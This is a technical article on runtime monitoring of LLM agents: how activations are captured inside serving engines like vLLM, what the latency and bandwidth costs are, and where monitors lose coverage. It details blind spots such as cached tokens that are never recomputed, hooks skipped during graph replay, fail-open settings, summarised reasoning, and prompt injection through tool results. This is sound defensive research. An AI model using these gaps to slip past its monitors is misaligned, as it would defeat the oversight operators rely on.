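# Runtime monitoring of deployed LLM agents: non-blocking instrumentation, latency overhead and what monitors can catch

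## How an agent is served, and where a monitor can read it

Runtime monitoring of language-model agents means reading signals from an agent while it works to judge whether it is causing harm or is about to. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with other software. The model writes a tool call, such as a shell command or a web request, which the software executes. The result is then added to the model's input, and the model writes again. An agent's trajectory is all the outputs, tool calls and results from one task. A bad tool call takes effect when the software runs it, often with nobody watching, while a chatbot's bad answer does most of its harm after a person has read it.

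Usage records suggest that people seldom step in while an agent works. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers' day-to-day use of Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. A user request led to an average of 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls, though a long tail raises the mean and the median request had only 2 tool calls. About nine in ten steps, each consisting of one model call and the tool calls it produces, started from a tool result rather than a new user message.

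### One step, from prompt to executed tool call

Suppose a developer has asked an agent to repair a failing test. The agent has already read some files, and its next step begins with everything accumulated so far: the request, the file contents, its own earlier outputs. This is the context. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, write its growth as

$$H_{i+1} = H_i \,\|\, \Phi(\theta_i, m_i, u_i) \,\|\, o_i$$

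where $H_i$ is the context before model call $i$, $\theta_i$ the reasoning text that the model writes for itself, $m_i$ its message to the user, $u_i$ its tool calls and $o_i$ the results. $\Phi$ puts the model's output into its chat format, and the double bar joins pieces end to end. Any of the parts may be empty.

The context goes to a serving engine, the software that runs a model for many users at once; vLLM and SGLang are two open-source examples. The engine splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and sends them through the model's layers. For each token, each layer computes an activation, which is a long vector of numbers. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces a score, or logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. The engine converts the logits into probabilities and uses these to pick the next token.

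The engine handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes many tokens of the prompt per forward pass. In decode, it generates the output, and each forward pass yields only one token per request because every token depends on the ones before it. Goodfire, a company that studies model internals, reports in *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* that the GPU's computing speed limits prefill, while its memory bandwidth limits decode, which is much slower per token.

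Decoding continues until the tool call is complete. Up to then, nothing has happened outside the model. The software around the model then reads the call, executes it and appends the result to the context. Then the next step begins.

Time to first token (TTFT) is the delay between a request and the first output token, and time per output token (TPOT) is the average delay between successive tokens after that. In the Codex data of Zhu and colleagues, the median step had 115,584 input tokens already in the engine's cache, 886 new input tokens and 184 output tokens. Estimated TTFT was 3.1 seconds, and decode ran at 61.3 tokens per second, so TPOT was about 16 milliseconds. At that rate, the 183 tokens after the first take 3.0 seconds, and the tool call is complete about 6.1 seconds after the request. The median tool (over both agents) finishes 0.3 seconds later. Because these medians come from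 separate distributions, their sum does not describe any real step, but it does show the order of magnitude: the model takes seconds to generate a tool call that runs in a fraction of a second.

These delays vary widely with the setting. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, measured a TTFT of 12 to 34 milliseconds for three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, under minimal load and with prompts of a few hundred tokens. TPOT for the 8-billion-parameter model was 7.0 milliseconds. The Codex figures come from far longer contexts, and client-side logs also include time spent in queues and on the network. TTFT and TPOT cover only a single model call, so *CacheWise* (2026), a study of coding-agent traffic, recommends session-level measures such as completion time. A small delay adds up over a session because it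 recurs at every step the agent takes.

### What the engine's shortcuts do to a reader of activations

Serving engines owe their speed to several optimizations, and each of them complicates the work of anyone who wants to read activations.

Requests that share a forward pass form a batch. With continuous batching, the engine adds new requests to the running batch as soon as others finish, so a request's row in the batch can change while the engine is still generating its output. During prefill, the engine may lay tokens from unrelated requests end to end in one flat list and may split a long prompt over several forward passes (chunked prefill). Rows of activations aren't labeled by request, so a monitor needs separate bookkeeping to match each row to its request.

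Prefix caching stores the engine's intermediate results for text it has already processed, so when a new request begins with the same text, the engine computes only what follows. This saves agents a lot of computation because each step repeats almost the whole context. Zhu and colleagues found that 95.7 percent of input tokens came from the cache. Cached tokens do not pass through the layers again, so they produce no new activations. In the median Codex step above, fewer than 1 percent of input tokens produce new ones. A monitor that uses activations must therefore read those of the cached tokens in the earlier step that computed them, or rely on the final prompt token. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) read the final token in *Language Model Security Modules* because vLLM always computes it.

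The cache also makes GPU memory scarce. When Yuan and colleagues raised the number of agents on one server from 15 to 20, the contexts no longer fit in memory. The share of input that came from the cache fell from 99 to 17 percent, and generation speed per request fell from 30 to 17 tokens per second. The experiment did not include a monitor, but it suggests that on a server near this limit, a monitor that reserves GPU memory for its own buffers could slow generation much more than the copying itself does.

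A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of GPU operations that the engine replays without running any Python code. Engines use CUDA graphs mostly in decode, where the overhead of launching each operation separately matters most. During replay, an observer written as an ordinary Python function may be skipped without raising an error. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a security problem. For each request, their system records whether every required observation took place, and it withholds the output if one is missing. The next section explains how to build an observer that works during replay.

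### Five reading points and who can reach them

A monitor can read an agent at five points, and which of these are available depends on who runs the monitor. The model's host runs the serving engine. An API customer sends requests to the host and receives the output. The owner of the machine where the agent acts controls the files, accounts and network that the tool calls access.

| Reading point | Model's host | API customer | Owner of the machine |
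|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Yes | No | No |
| Output probabilities | Yes | Sometimes, for visible text | No |
| Reasoning text | In full | A summary or nothing | At most what the customer gets |
| Tool calls | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the agent's logs |
| Effects outside the model | Only what tool results report | Only what tool results report | Yes |

One organisation may hold several of these positions. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers and its agents on its own machines holds all three, and can read everything in the table.

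Monitors can read activations at many places inside each layer, including the attention and MLP blocks, but most often read the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its contribution. A few quantities cannot be captured even by the host. For example, Yu and colleagues could not capture attention scores without modifying the fused GPU routines that modern engines use. Activations are attractive because they are available before the token is generated, but Zhang and colleagues point out that they can reveal only behaviour that the model represents internally.

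Output probabilities show how likely the model rated each token it wrote. They are the least informative of the signals here, and customers cannot count on getting them. The sample response in OpenAI's API guide *Reasoning models* has a log-probability field for the visible answer but none for the reasoning.

Hosts and customers differ most in their access to reasoning text. OpenAI does not expose raw reasoning tokens but offers summaries on request. Anthropic's guide *Thinking* states that no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. Recent Claude models return an empty reasoning field by default, and customers who opt in receive a summary written by a different model. A customer's monitor therefore misses any reasoning the summary omits. It cannot recover that reasoning from the local logs of Claude Code or Codex, because both agents encrypt it there. Whoever hosts OpenAI's open-weight model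 gpt-oss, however, gets the raw reasoning in a separate channel, as the company's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains.

How much a monitor loses without the reasoning text depends on the model. Yuan and colleagues broke down the output of two open-weight models on five sets of agent tasks. With reasoning switched on, reasoning text made up 29 to 41 percent of Qwen3.6-27B's output tokens and 46 to 68 percent of Gemma4-31B's. With reasoning off, most of the output was tool calls, up to 98 percent for Gemma.

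Tool calls are the one signal that all three parties can see, because software has to read them in order to execute them. The logs of both coding agents store the calls as plain text, with their arguments and results. But a call may not show what it does. The most common tool for both agents was command execution. The effect of a command that searches a file for a word is clear from the call, but a command that runs a script does whatever the script contains, and the agent may have written that script forty steps earlier.

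For that reason, a monitor can also read the effects separately. The owner of the machine can watch which files change, which processes start and which addresses the machine contacts, whatever the tool call looked like. The host finds out about an effect only if the tool result mentions it, and a program can upload a directory and print only "done".

### Monitors, detection and prevention

A monitor reads one or more of these points in a run and assigns a safety score, a number for how likely or how severe harm is. The score may apply to a single token, a tool call or a whole trajectory. A yes-or-no verdict comes from applying a threshold to the score.

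Runtime monitoring is easy to confuse with logging, performance metrics and safety training. Logging records what happened without judging it, although a monitor can score a log afterwards. Performance metrics show how well the serving system is running. Yu and colleagues describe the usual instrumentation (GPU and memory use, error logs, and traces of where a request spent its time), all of which could look healthy while an agent copies out a customer database. Safety training changes the model's weights before deployment, which makes harmful behaviour less likely on every run but doesn't check individual runs. Monitoring is still needed for the runs on which training fails.

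A monitor's score cannot prevent harm on its own. Detection means learning that harm has occurred or is under way, and prevention means stopping it before it takes effect. A monitor that flags an email one second after it was sent has detected the leak too late to prevent it. Detection is still valuable when an operator can undo the damage, revoke the agent's credentials or halt the rest of the trajectory. Prevention also requires a component that can hold back the output. Zhang and colleagues build a release gate, which holds a response until the required evaluations have finished and then releases either the response or a fixed refusal.

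### Blocking and non-blocking monitors

A blocking monitor must return its verdict before the text goes out or the action runs. A non-blocking monitor computes its score in parallel or afterwards, while the agent continues. Commercial products offer both. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, describes a check on the user's input that runs alongside the model by default. OpenAI warns that tools may already have run by the time the check triggers, but a developer can set it to run first. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the same choice for text sent to the user in pieces. In synchronous mode, the filter scans each piece before sending it. In asynchronous mode, pieces go out immediately, and the filter blocks later pieces once it finds something inappropriate.

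A non-blocking monitor avoids the delay of checking each tool call before it runs, but a harmful call may already have run when its score arrives. Using the averages from Zhu and colleagues, a one-second blocking check before each tool call, with calls made one at a time, would add about 11 seconds to a 4.3-minute request. A request at the 90th percentile has 30 tool calls and would take an extra 30 seconds. Whether a non-blocking monitor can score a call before it runs depends on the relative speed of the monitor and the tool, which a later section covers.

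A blocking monitor can stop only the actions that pass through it. In OpenAI's toolkit, for example, the guardrails that wrap tool calls do not cover the built-in shell and file-patching tools. The monitor can also crash or time out, and the operator must then choose whether to refuse the action (fail closed) or let it through (fail open). OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends failing closed for cybersecurity work.

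"Non-blocking" can also describe how a monitor captures signals. Capture is non-blocking if the GPU keeps generating tokens while the monitor collects its data, whether or not anyone waits for the verdict. The main implementation by Zhang and colleagues combines non-blocking capture with a blocking gate. It scores activations on the GPU without making generation wait for the host processor, but it withholds the whole response from the user until generation has ended and the monitor has finished.

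## Hooks on the forward pass: capturing activations while the model generates

To read an activation, a monitor needs a hook, which is code that runs at the point in the forward pass where that activation exists. The hook reads or copies the activation, and the model continues with its next operation.

PyTorch, the library in which developers write most open models, has a built-in function for this. A PyTorch model consists of nested modules. A layer is a module, and so are the attention and MLP blocks inside it. The function `register_forward_hook` attaches a Python function to a module, and PyTorch calls that function whenever the module finishes its computation. In simplified form:

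```
def save_activation(module, inputs, output):
    store(output.to("cpu"))       # copy from GPU memory to host memory

model.layers[16].register_forward_hook(save_activation)
model(batch)                      # save_activation runs after layer 16
```

This is often sufficient for offline research on a small model, but it slows generation badly in a serving engine because of how the GPU receives its work.

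### Why a forward hook stalls the engine

The model's Python code runs on the host, the server's ordinary processor. The host does little of the arithmetic itself. It sends the GPU a long series of short programs, called kernels, and normally runs ahead of it: while the GPU is still computing layer 16, the host has already queued the kernels for layer 17. The hook above breaks this pattern:

1. The host queues the kernels for layer 16 and calls the hook.
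2. The hook requests a copy of the activation in host memory. The GPU has not finished computing it, so the host waits.
3. The GPU finishes layer 16 and sends the activation across the link to the host.
4. The host returns to the model's code and queues layer 17. Until those kernels arrive, the GPU is idle.

Yu and colleagues found that the first version of vLLM Hook, an IBM Research plug-in that reads model internals in vLLM, made a synchronous copy to the host in each hook. Copying and computing therefore took turns when they could have overlapped. With a hook on every layer, this happens at every layer for every generated token.

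An engineer could remove the wait by having the hook queue the copy and return immediately. But the hook would still be a Python function, and CUDA graphs are recordings of GPU operations, so they can't include one. *Foundry* (2026), a paper on starting serving engines faster, describes how an engine makes such a recording. It runs an ordinary forward pass in capture mode, during which the CUDA software records every kernel launch and memory copy, and the dependencies between them. From then on, the host starts the whole sequence with one command, which does not rerun any Python code that ran during the recording.

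A forward hook therefore works in decode only if the operator turns CUDA graphs off. The whole engine then falls back to eager execution, in which the host launches every kernel separately, so unmonitored requests slow down too. Losing the graphs can slow decoding more than copying the activations does. When Yu and colleagues replaced their GPU-side capture with Python callbacks, about 95 percent of the time added to a decode step was extra computation time and only about 5 percent was transfer.

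Hooks are easier to use during prefill than during decode. In decode, each active request contributes one token, so an engine can cover the likely batch sizes with a modest set of recorded CUDA graphs. Prompts vary far more in length, and *CoRun* (2026), a paper on reproducible inference, explains that engines therefore commonly run prefill eagerly, without those graphs. When Goodfire modified SGLang to collect activations, it needed only prefill, so it could leave out CUDA graph support and keep the changes small. An agent monitor can't limit itself to prefill, because the model writes its tool calls during decode.

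Prefill may not stay eager either. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) covers full graphs for prefill and "breakable" graphs, which leave gaps for eager code between recorded segments. In principle, a forward hook could run in one of those gaps, but only if the engine breaks the graph at the point the monitor is meant to read.

### Recording the copy inside the graph

Since a graph records GPU operations, the way around the problem is to make the capture a GPU operation. PyTorch lets developers add operators of their own, and a call to one can sit in the model's code like any other step:

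```
buffer = allocate_on_gpu(max_tokens, width)   # once, before recording

def capture(x):                # custom GPU operator
    copy_on_gpu(x, buffer)     # stays inside GPU memory

# in the model's code:
x = layer_16(x)
capture(x)
x = layer_17(x)
```

The call must be in place before the engine records its graphs, so that the recording includes the copy and every replay repeats it. The host runs no Python for the capture and does not wait for it. Moving the data off the GPU is a separate job that can overlap with later computation. The next section covers it.

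Replay restricts such an operator because the recorded operations use fixed memory addresses and sizes, so the buffer must exist beforehand and stay where it is. Batches vary in size, so engines pad them. In the example from *CoRun*, a step with 31 tokens uses a graph recorded for 32, with one dummy token added. An operator that copies the whole batch also copies the dummy row, which the monitor must ignore.

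The graph also can't take a different path for each request, so a monitor that captures only some requests has to express the choice as data that the recorded kernel reads. In DMI-Lib, the system that Yu and colleagues built, hooks that the operator disables in advance never enter the graph. Before each step, the host can write a list of the requests that the remaining hooks should capture, and the recorded kernel copies only those requests' rows.

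PyTorch treats HookPoint, DMI-Lib's capture primitive, as an ordinary module. A developer adds it with two lines of code, one to register it and one to place it. It can go between any two operations in the model's PyTorch code, whereas a forward hook can reach only the inputs and outputs of existing modules. When the forward pass reaches a HookPoint, a custom operator copies the tensor (the block of numbers passing through) into a ring buffer, a fixed block of GPU memory that is reused from the start once writing reaches the end. The original tensor continues through the model unchanged.

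Zhang and colleagues built the capture operator in Language Model Security Modules (LMSM) for enforcement, so it has to detect missed copies. If a copy into the fixed buffer fails to run, the buffer still holds the previous step's activations, and a probe would return an ordinary score for them. The operator therefore writes the current step number into a second buffer each time it copies. Before the engine computes the logits, a GPU kernel compares this number with the expected number from the host. If they differ, the affected requests count as failures and the user gets a fixed refusal. Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing the capture for 384 requests and dropping a single observation for 32 others, and all 416 ended in refusals.

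Compilation can also remove a capture without anyone noticing. vLLM caches the models it compiles, and a version compiled before the operator installed the monitor would contain no capture. LMSM adds its capture settings to the key under which vLLM stores the compiled model, so vLLM can't reuse an old version. DMI-Lib's users have to turn the cache off, according to the setup instructions in its code repository, *DMI*, which describes the software as a research preview.

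A third implementation, *ProbeX*, is one developer's repository and has not been peer reviewed. Its operator, or "tap", copies the residual stream at one chosen layer into a fixed buffer, and it works in vLLM and SGLang. The developer compared the captured activations with those from Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used library without these serving optimizations, and found a cosine similarity of 0.9999, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction.

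That comparison is useful because a hook can easily capture the wrong tensor. In both engines a layer returns two tensors, and only their sum is the residual stream that researchers usually train probes on. A hook that saved only the first tensor would produce vectors of the right size with the wrong content. Zhang and colleagues similarly let LMSM use a layer's output as a capture point only for models where they have checked that the output matches Transformers, which so far means Gemma 3.

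### The plug-ins, then and now

vLLM Hook has since moved to recorded capture. In the version that Ko and Chen (2026), in *vLLM.hook*, presented at the ICML conference, it installed forward hooks when vLLM loaded the model. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, describe a redesign that builds capture into the CUDA graphs by default. It allocates a fixed buffer for each layer before recording and adds code around the engine's forward step to sort and collect what the buffers hold. Forward hooks remain as an option, in eager mode only. The slowdowns that Yu and colleagues measured for vLLM Hook therefore belong to the old design.

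*vLLM-lens*, a plug-in from a UK government repository, used forward hooks in release 1.1.0. A researcher asks for the residual stream of particular layers in an individual request, and the plug-in sets up the hooks, moves the activations to host memory and returns them with the response. According to ProbeX's developer, the plug-in forces the whole engine to use eager execution. Operators should check whether this still holds in release 1.3.0.

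| Tool | How it captures | What it reads | CUDA graphs in decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM Hook, version 0 | Forward hooks | Attention queries and keys, residual stream | No |
| vLLM Hook, version 1 | Recorded operator, a buffer per layer | The same | Yes, by default |
| vLLM-Lens 1.1.0 | Forward hooks | Residual stream | No |
| DMI-Lib | Recorded operator, ring buffer | Most tensors in the model's PyTorch code | Yes |
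| LMSM | Recorded operator, fixed buffer and step number | One module input or layer output per policy | Yes |
| ProbeX | Recorded operator, fixed buffer | Residual stream at one layer | Yes |

vLLM can also export hidden states (the residual stream after chosen layers) without a plug-in. Yu and colleagues found that in version 0.17 this worked only for prefill, so it could not follow a tool call as the model writes it. It also depends on vLLM's machinery for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens for the main model to check. IBM's *vLLM.hook*, the plug-in's repository page, notes that loading the draft model leaves less GPU memory for the cache.

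### What a hook can read, and when it changes the output

Yu and colleagues checked each capture point in a transformer layer, using a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on vLLM. They could read the residual stream at several places in the layer, the outputs of its normalization steps, and the input, middle and output of the MLP block. In the attention block, they could read the queries, keys and values (the three vectors that attention computes for each token) and the block's output. They could also read the final logits.

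Attention weights, which measure how strongly each token draws on each earlier one, are the exception. Fused kernels such as FlashAttention, which combine several operations, compute the weights piece by piece and never store the full table, so a hook has nothing to copy. A slower attention routine can store the table, and Yu and colleagues used one to display attention patterns.

vLLM Hook takes another route and captures the queries and keys, from which an analysis program can calculate the weights afterwards. For one attention head, the weight that token $t$ gives to an earlier token $j$ is

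$$a_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $q_t$ is the query of token $t$, $k_j$ the key of token $j$ and $d$ the length of these vectors. A monitor rarely needs the whole table. The example configuration that Ko and colleagues give for detecting prompt injection, where text in the model's input tries to take over its behaviour, lists 41 attention heads in an 8-billion-parameter model and keeps the query of the last token only. The resulting score measures how much attention those heads pay to the original instruction, and a low score suggests an attack.

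Reading an activation can slightly change what the model computes. A compiler speeds up a model by merging neighbouring operations, so that intermediate results stay in the GPU's fast registers at 32-bit precision. A hook between two of these operations forces the GPU to write the intermediate result to memory in the model's number format, usually bf16, which has only 16 bits and is much less precise. Just above 1, bf16 values are 1/128 apart, so 1.003 is rounded to 1. The next operation then uses the rounded number.

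In tests on Qwen3-0.6B with 32-bit numbers, the output stayed bit-for-bit identical at every readable point. In bf16, it also stayed identical when the hook captured values, attention outputs, MLP activations or logits, but it changed when the hook captured queries or keys. A monitor needs queries and keys to reconstruct attention weights, so the workaround for fused attention may introduce small numerical differences. Yu and colleagues tested only their own hooks on one model, and other combinations may behave differently.

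This hardly matters for most monitoring, but it can matter when an operator compares an agent's behaviour with and without a monitor. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the text may continue differently from there. Identical prompts may therefore give different trajectories, even at temperature zero (always taking the most likely token).

Large models are harder to instrument because engines split them across several GPUs. With tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer, so an activation captured inside a block may be only a fragment. Goodfire avoided this by reading the residual stream after the GPUs had combined their results. vLLM-Lens also reads after this step, and captures on only one GPU because all of them then hold the same vector. DMI-Lib captures and labels what each GPU holds, so that an analysis program can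 join the fragments later. LMSM does not support tensor parallelism, so for now it cannot be used with models too large for one GPU.

### Keeping each activation with its request

Under continuous batching, the unlabeled rows of a captured batch keep changing hands. Suppose the engine is decoding three requests, and B finishes after the first step:

| Row | First step | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A |
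| 1 | B | C |
| 2 | C | D |

If a monitor keeps a running score for each row, at the next step it adds C's activation to B's score, and D, which has just arrived, starts with C's history. If B was harmless and C is writing an exploit, B's low score could bring C's under the threshold. If B was writing the exploit and C is harmless, B's high score could cause C's user to receive a refusal.

To prevent this, the monitor needs the engine's record of which rows of the activation tensor belong to which request. vLLM-Lens reads two lists that vLLM prepares for every forward pass, one of request identifiers and one of the boundaries between their tokens. If the identifiers are A, B and C and the boundaries are 0, 5, 6 and 9, then rows 0 to 4 belong to A, row 5 to B and rows 6 to 8 to C. DMI-Lib's host process records before each pass which requests and tokens each hook will capture. It queues these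 records and matches them with the tensors as they arrive from the GPU, which works as long as both stay in the same order.

A monitor that scores each token separately needs only correct labels, but one that accumulates evidence over many tokens must also store that evidence separately for each request and clear it at the right time. LMSM gives each request a slot in GPU memory when the engine admits it and frees the slot when the request ends. The request keeps the same slot even when it changes rows.

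Zhang and colleagues tested this under conditions meant to cause mix-ups. They submitted each of 852 prompts twice, with up to 32 or 128 requests running at once and arriving either in bursts or staggered. They capped answers at 512 tokens so that requests kept entering and leaving. In each of the 14 runs with their own probes, the engine reused the rows of finished requests more than 1,500 times. Another eight runs used published interpretability tools instead. Across all 37,488 request executions, no evidence, stored state or decision reached the wrong request.

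If the executions were independent, zero errors in 37,488 would put the true error rate below about 1 in 12,500 with 95 percent confidence. They were not independent, because requests in a run share batches and software, and the tests could have missed a bug that needs a rare combination of settings. Still, the tests directly targeted the conditions where mix-ups would be expected.

With the standard GPU kernels, the probe policies gave the two copies of a prompt different decisions in 0.8 to 6.3 percent of pairs. Zhang and colleagues trace this to GPU rounding, which is affected by the other requests in the batch and can change the generated text and the score. In a slower vLLM mode that removes this effect, the decisions matched in all 5,964 pairs. Seeing the same prompt pass once and fail once therefore does not by itself show that the monitor has confused two users.

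Zhang and colleagues then removed the bookkeeping to see how much it contributes. They kept the same probes and thresholds but stored the evidence by batch row and stopped clearing it when a new request arrived. Under a policy that checks the evidence after every decode step, this changed 904 of 1,704 decisions. In 878 of those, the altered system let through a request from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful prompts, that the intact system had refused.

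Some of the 878 responses may have been harmless, because the model declines many of these prompts on its own. In the main evaluation, about 39 percent of its HarmBench responses were harmful when no monitor intervened. The result is still alarming, because nobody was attacking the system and the probes were as accurate as before. An evaluation that runs prompts one at a time would have missed the fault, because a single request can't be mixed up with another.

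LMSM handled the same damage much better under a different policy, which evaluates its rules once, after 64 generated tokens. Its records of observations and evaluations had gaps for the affected requests, and it refused them. The policy that checks at every step had no way to detect either change, and it based its decision on another request's evidence.

Zhang and colleagues studied single-turn requests, and LMSM deletes a request's state when the request finishes. The engine treats each step of an agent as a new request, so to detect harm that builds up over forty steps, a monitor needs an identifier for the whole session. The software around the model has to supply that identifier.

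### Tokens the engine never recomputes

Prefix caching causes a different kind of gap. Hooks capture activations only for tokens that go through the layers, so they miss everything the engine takes from its cache.

If an agent has 50,000 tokens of cached context and its latest tool result adds 800, a probe meant to average over the whole context would receive activations for only 800 of the 50,800 tokens, or 1.6 percent. It would still produce an average, but that average would describe almost nothing except the latest tool result.

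ProbeX's developer measured the effect in SGLang on requests that shared a long prefix. Monitors that read interior prompt tokens missed 94.4 percent. Probes that read only the last token were unaffected, because the engine always computes that token. Its activations with and without the cache had a cosine similarity of 0.99997. Forcing the engine to recompute the whole prompt fixed the problem for interior tokens but cut throughput by a factor of about 2.2.

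These figures carry the same caveat as everything else in ProbeX. The repository includes a script that reproduces the headline numbers in a few seconds, but it uses stored result files, so it confirms the calculation but not the measurement. Checking the measurement requires rerunning the experiments on rented GPUs, using code the developer supplies. The mechanism is better supported, since Zhang and colleagues describe the same behaviour in vLLM and built LMSM around it. The exact percentage depends mostly on how much of the prompt the requests share. Usage logs collected by Zhu and colleagues show that this share is just as high for coding agents.

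Full recomputation would probably reduce throughput by more than a factor of 2.2 for such agents. In the median Codex step from those logs, cached tokens outnumber new ones by about 130 to 1, so the model would have to process more than a hundred times as many prompt tokens. Overall throughput would fall by less than that, because decoding also takes time.

How serious the gap is depends on whether the monitor read the cached tokens when they first passed through the layers. A web page with a hidden instruction enters an agent's context as new tokens, so a monitor running at that moment can read all of them. It can also read the agent's own tool calls, which always pass through the layers one token at a time as the model writes them. Harmful text can slip past if the operator switches monitoring on halfway through a session, or if the first request with that text came from a customer whose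 traffic nobody monitors. It can also slip past a newly installed probe, which has no scores for anything already in the cache.

A monitor could also store the scores it has already computed. In the models discussed here, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, which makes prefix caching possible. The token's score therefore stays valid, apart from rounding, as long as the text, model and probe stay the same. Storing one number per token takes far less memory than storing the activation, and a monitor that averages over the context could combine the stored scores with new ones. The monitor would have to match stored scores to each cached prefix and discard them when the probe changes. None of the systems described above is documented as storing scores this way.

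A monitor that reconstructs attention weights needs the keys of all earlier tokens, but a hook that captures keys as the model computes them gets only the new ones. The monitor would have to read the earlier keys from the engine's cache or keep its own copies.

For an agent, the simplest option is to read the activation at the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the full context and is about to write its next action. Ko and colleagues include such a monitor among the examples for vLLM Hook. Before each step, a probe on the last prompt token estimates the probability that the agent's next action will follow an instruction injected through a tool result. The probe needs only one activation per step, and prefix caching does not interfere with it. But it can detect an injected instruction only if the model's state at that one token reflects it, and the instruction may be tens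 of thousands of tokens earlier.

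## The asynchronous queue between model and monitor

After a hook copies an activation, the data has to leave the GPU and reach the monitor, the software that scores it. A queue sits between the model and the monitor because the monitor may score activations more slowly than the model produces them. If the monitor falls behind for long, the model slows down, the scores arrive late, or some requests get no score.

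### One activation's path through Ring²

DMI-Lib's queue, Ring², consists of two ring buffers, one for the data and one for short descriptions of it. Suppose an agent is writing a shell command while nine other requests share its batch, and a hook captures the output of layer 16. In a model of width 4,096 with 16-bit numbers, each request contributes 8 KiB, so the captured tensor is 80 KiB.

The hook's GPU kernel copies the tensor into the payload ring, and the engine can then reuse the original tensor's memory as usual. The ring is separate from the memory for the engine's KV cache (the stored keys and values of earlier tokens), so a backlog of captured data can't take space from the cache. vLLM's own extraction feature instead manages hidden states in the same paged memory system as the KV cache. That makes it compatible with prefix caching and chunked prefill, but the space it needs grows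 with the number of tokens in memory.

The last group of GPU threads to finish copying writes a 64-byte descriptor into the other ring. The descriptor gives the position and length of the data and includes a flag that marks the data as ready. The kernel makes the data visible before it sets the flag, so the host can't read a half-written tensor.

The GPU and the host CPU can both address the descriptor ring, which normally resides in host memory. The drain thread, which runs on the host, continuously checks the ring's flags. Because the flags are usually in host memory, these checks put little traffic on PCIe, the link between GPU and host. The GPU never has to stop to report that a tensor is ready, but the polling uses CPU time.

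The drain thread copies tensors in batches, sending each batch when enough entries or bytes have accumulated or a timeout expires. With a hook on all 32 layers and a decode step of 7 milliseconds, sending each tensor separately would mean more than 4,000 transfers per second, each with a fixed overhead. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact · Router and orchestration* describes a similar saving elsewhere in the serving software, where updating certain metrics once per response instead of at every streamed chunk roughly halved the frontend's processor time in a diagnostic test. Batching delays the first tensor in each batch, which doesn't matter for analysis the next day but might matter for a monitor that has to judge a tool call within a fraction of a second.

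The batch arrives in pinned memory, host memory that the operating system cannot move or swap out. The GPU can write to it directly while the host does other work. Pinned memory is limited, so another thread copies the data into ordinary memory and frees the pinned space for the next batch. Yu and colleagues accept this extra copy because transfers would otherwise have to wait for space.

The bytes still lack labels. DMI-Lib's data exporter adds them on the host, so the GPU doesn't have to handle them. The exporter pairs the tensor with the record that the host queued before the forward pass, restores the tensor's shape and cuts it into ten slices, one of which now carries the agent's request identifier.

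Finally, the exporter delivers the slices to a consumer, which in the current implementation is the ClickHouse database. A database suits later analysis, but a monitor meant to stop a tool call would have to query it constantly or replace this last stage. Yu and colleagues measured how much the pipeline slows the model but not how long an activation takes to reach the consumer, and an operator who wants to prevent harm needs both figures.

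### How much data the link can carry

Whether the queue keeps up depends mostly on how much the monitor exports per token. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, such as Llama-3.1-8B, one layer's activation for one token takes

$$4096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 8 \text{ KiB}$$

and all 32 layers take 256 KiB. If a probe on the GPU turns the activations into a single 32-bit score, only 4 bytes have to leave the GPU, which is 65,536 times less.

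For a realistic token rate, the table uses the 23,995 prompt tokens per second that ProjectDMX, the group behind DMI-Lib, reports in *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*. That rate was measured during capture with Qwen3-4B on one Nvidia A100 at a batch size of 32. It is a high estimate for the table's 8-billion-parameter model, which would be slower on the same GPU. The group's *Beyond Hidden States* reports that DMI-Lib's fullest setting, also included in the table, captures about 13 times as much data per token as the hidden states alone. The last column shows how long a 2 GB ring would take to fill if the host stopped emptying it.

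| What leaves the GPU | Per token | Data rate in prefill | 2 GB ring full after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 4 bytes | 96 kB/s | 5.8 hours |
| One layer | 8 KiB | 0.20 GB/s | 10 seconds |
| All 32 layers | 256 KiB | 6.3 GB/s | 0.32 seconds |
| Fullest setting | About 3.3 MiB | 82 GB/s | 0.02 seconds |

The A100's PCIe link can carry at most about 32 GB/s in each direction. Assume it manages 25 GB/s in practice. One layer then uses less than 1 percent of the link and all 32 layers use about a quarter, but the fullest setting needs more than three times what the link can carry. If production $P$ exceeds the draining rate $D$, an empty ring of capacity $C$ fills after

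$$t = \frac{C}{P - D}$$

which for the fullest setting is 2 / (82 − 25), or about 35 milliseconds. Doubling the ring would buy another 35 milliseconds.

The same calculation limits what can be concluded from ProjectDMX's benchmark. Qwen3-4B has a width of 2,560, so its 37 hidden states take about 190 kB per token, while the setting that captures the most data takes about 2.5 MB. At 23,995 tokens per second, that setting would produce 59 GB/s, nearly twice the theoretical limit of the A100's link to the host, yet throughput fell by only 2.7 percent. Unless the true volume was much smaller, the link can't have carried the whole stream for long. The benchmark also excluded storage overhead. The project's repository, *DMI*, offers a mode that discards the data as soon as it reaches the host, which is useful for testing transport but leaves out any slowness in the consumer.

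The consumer may well be the bottleneck. If it can process 2 GB/s, exporting all 32 layers at the prefill rate fills the ring buffer in 0.47 seconds, even though three-quarters of the link's bandwidth is unused.

Decode produces data much more slowly. If 32 agents each generate 61 tokens per second, the rate in the Codex logs, all 32 layers together produce about 0.5 GB/s, and the fullest setting produces less than 7 GB/s. Overload is therefore most likely while the engine reads long inputs such as files, web pages and other tool results, which are also where an attacker would inject instructions.

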